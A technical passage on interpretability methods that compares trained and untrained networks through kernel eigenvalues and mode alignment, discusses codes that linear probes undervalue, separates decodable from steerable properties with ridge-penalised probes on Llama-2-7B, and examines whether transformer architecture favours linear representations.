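Training can change the eigenvalues, the alignment with the property, or both. To find out which change accounts for a gap in scores, a researcher can combine the eigenvalues of one network with the alignments of the other. With $a$ and $b$ each standing for "trained" or "untrained", the predicted error is

$$E^{ab} = \sum_i W_i^{b}\, E_i(\lambda^{a}),$$

where $E_i$ is the error on mode $i$ from the learning-curve formula. The modes are paired by rank, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

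Suppose the untrained kernel is the one from the worked example, and 60% of the property's variance lies on its strong modes. Training raises the strong modes' share of the eigenvalues from 50% to 80%, and their share of the property from 60% to 95%. With 100 examples and no penalty, the four combinations give:

| Eigenvalues | Alignment | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 0.64 | 0.030 |
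| Trained | Untrained | 0.64 | 0.048 |
| Untrained | Trained | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.95 | 0.076 |

Changing only the eigenvalues raises the reverse $R^2$ by more than half but leaves the probe score at 0.64. The probe score alone would therefore not show that training had changed such a network. Changing the alignment accounts for nearly all of the gain in the probe score. If both changes matter, the effect of each can depend on which is made first, and averaging over the two orders gives a fairer split.

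Canatar and colleagues made this swap between trained and untrained versions of ResNet-50, using each combination to predict recorded activity in area IT of the visual cortex. The trained network's alignments gave a much lower error with either network's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues fell off visibly faster in the untrained network, but exchanging them made little difference to the error. Better alignment therefore accounted for the gain from training.

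In V1, an early visual area, trained networks predicted recorded activity only slightly better than untrained ones. The gap was also small on another V1 dataset with 1,250 images. Random features may already capture much of what V1 responds to, but the small gap does not show that training left the activations unchanged.

Sometimes the eigenvalues, rather than the alignments, cause a difference. When Canatar and colleagues combined eigenvalues and alignments from early and late stages of trained networks, the early eigenvalues gave better predictions for V1 with either set of alignments. The swap is artificial, because the fifth mode of one network is usually a different function from the fifth mode of the other. The mixed combinations describe no real network, so they can explain a gap in terms of the formula but can't predict what another training method would produce.

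### Codes that variance and linearity undervalue

A network can represent a property faithfully and still get a low reverse $R^2$ because the property is rare. If one property is present in 1% of inputs and another in half of them, and both move the activations equally far, the rarer one has a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99$ instead of $0.25$, so its reverse $R^2$ is about 25 times smaller.

Curved codes cause a different error. Suppose two units encode an angle $\theta$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and all angles are equally common. The angle determines the activations completely, but a linear function of $\theta$ explains only $3/\pi^2$, or 30%, of their variance. Describing the angle by its sine and cosine instead raises this reverse $R^2$ to 1. On 3D Shapes, the untrained DINOv3 led the trained network by 0.56 when Kutluozen and colleagues encoded cyclic properties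 by sine and cosine, but trailed it by 0.075 when they encoded every property as a single number.

A linear probe can fail when a network is in superposition, meaning that it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a boundary that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations. Sparse coding, which looks for a small set of active concepts separately for each input, can recover the concepts in cases where a linear probe fails.

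The share of variance a property takes up in a representation also does not measure its importance to the network. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the network output both the easy and the hard property almost perfectly, but the easy one took up far more variance. The difference narrowed when the network was trained on the hard property first, so the reverse $R^2$ depends partly on the order of learning. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that researchers may miss an important property with little variance if they do not already know to look for it.

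### Readable does not mean used

A property may dominate the activations without affecting the network's output. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, separates three claims. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those the probe was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input. It is steerable if changing the probe's signal in the activations changes what the model does. Only steerability concerns whether the model uses the property, and testing it requires intervening on the activations.

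Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that the ridge penalty can decide whether such an intervention works. For centred data, the probe's weight on a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the component's covariance with the property, $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Even an unrelated component has some accidental covariance with the property, of typical size $\sigma_i\sigma_y/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_y$ is the property's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is about $\sigma_y/(\sigma_i\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. A penalty prevents this, as it does at the error peak.

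They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using 8,000 prompts and people's birth years as the property. For pairs of people, they replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's, then checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to make this intervention work.

| Direction | Probe error on its own data | Error after intervention | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
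|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

An error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention, so the unpenalized probe's direction had practically no effect. The unpenalized probe's prediction error on held-out people would have been some warning, since it rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalized probe.

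In the second test, a probe's failure at steering did not show up in its held-out accuracy. A small transformer had learned to predict a process with three hidden states, and the probes read out the probabilities of those states. The unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalized one on held-out sequences, but steering with it barely changed the output. However, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ carried 92% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. A variance that small could be rounding error, so part of this result may be a numerical artifact.

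The best penalty in these tests is the one that makes interventions most accurate, and it may differ from the one that gives the best predictions of held-out labels. A comparison with untrained copies should still use the penalty tuned for prediction, because the comparison is meant to measure how well a probe can read the labels. Steering the network may then require a stronger penalty, though too strong a penalty made steering worse. The evidence comes from one language model, one small transformer and regression probes, so it may not carry over to classifiers. Emneby and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that interventions can mislead when they push activations to values that never occur naturally.

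### Whether architecture favours linear codes

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture itself makes properties linearly readable. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the one from the last layer to the scores for the next word. If a property has to pass through such a map in every context, the activations must carry it in the same linear subspace each time.

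Their theorem assumes much of what it concludes, because it applies only to properties that a linear function of the activations can already recover. The interesting suggestion is that many useful properties meet this condition because later parts of the network must read them linearly.

To test the idea, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output map with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the transformer reached about 95% accuracy on the task, but a linear probe for the same answer reached only about 20%. In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier studies of modular arithmetic had found, and the linear probe succeeded. With a nonlinear output, then, the transformer did not have to make the answer linearly readable, though it sometimes did.

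This argument could explain why training often makes a network's own outputs linearly readable near its last layer. It gives no reason to expect the same of properties the network never has to pass on. It also can't replace the untrained baseline, because an untrained transformer has the same linear maps.
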